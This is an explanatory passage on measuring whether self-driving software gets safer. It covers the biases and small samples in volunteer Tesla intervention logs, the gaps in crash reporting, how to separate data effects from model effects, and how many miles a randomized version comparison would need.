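Some Tesla owners log their trips on volunteer websites, which calculate the miles between critical interventions for each software version. Unlike California's reports, these logs identify the version, but the volunteers are not a random sample, and each decides what "critical" means. Enthusiasts may try a new version on their hardest routes in its first week and then go back to commuting, which would make the version appear to improve with age. An owner who has learned that the car fails at one junction may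 take over before reaching it and record no failure.

The samples are also small. With 40 critical interventions in 20,000 miles, a version averages 500 miles between them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 370 to 680 miles. A new version would have to be roughly 50% better for a sample of similar size to reliably show an improvement.

Tesla's robotaxis fall under the same federal crash-reporting rules as Waymo's cars. The reports filed under these rules give the number of crashes but not the miles driven, so they can't show whether the crash rate is rising or falling. IIHS calculated a rate only for Waymo because it was the only company with mileage figures. If an employee rides along to supervise, the reports also leave out crashes the employee prevents.

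### Telling data apart from everything else

Even a clear fall in failures wouldn't show that more training data caused it. Waymo attributes its record to many things, including laser and radar sensors, detailed maps, larger models, a separate layer that checks the planned path, simulation, and a repeated cycle of finding failures and retraining. The hub also lists remote assistance as part of the reason the service could grow safely.

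A company could separate the effect of new data from that of a new model by training the old and new models on each of the old and new datasets, then testing all four combinations on the same simulated scenes. Suppose the results are as follows, in failures per million simulated miles.

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 70 |
| New model | 60 | 30 |

The new data cuts failures by 30% in the old model and by 50% in the new one. Because the new model makes better use of the data, there is no single correct way to divide the improvement between the two. DriveGPT's results suggest that this kind of interaction is common, since larger models helped only when there was enough data. Someone who saw only that failures fell from 100 to 30 might credit the whole drop to the data.

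The same approach works for sensors and maps. Engineers can retrain a model without the radar signal or the map and count the extra failures. For remote help, they can record the number of requests per mile. If failures fall by half while requests double, people may be handling the hard cases that the software still can't.

Simulation may not match the road, so a company would also want to run two versions at the same time on randomly chosen cars in the same cities. This would control for streets, weather and season, but crashes are too rare for the comparison to work well. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, detecting a 20% improvement with 80% probability takes about 530 million miles for each version. At its pace in early 2026, Waymo's fleet would need more than five years to drive that distance for both.

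Comparing versions is faster when the event being measured is more frequent. If the cars brake dangerously late 100 times per million miles, the same comparison takes about 3.5 million miles per version, which Waymo's fleet could cover in two weeks. But like other near misses, late braking may not help predict collisions with people the car never detects.

Engineers can also look at which failures a data fix reduces. If a company adds thousands of clips of school buses and changes nothing else, failures around school buses should fall while failures around cyclists stay about the same. If both fall equally, something other than the clips is probably responsible. This comparison requires a log of failures by type, with the software version, the miles driven and how often the cars encountered each situation. California's reports lack software versions and encounter counts, and Waymo's hub combines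 all versions.
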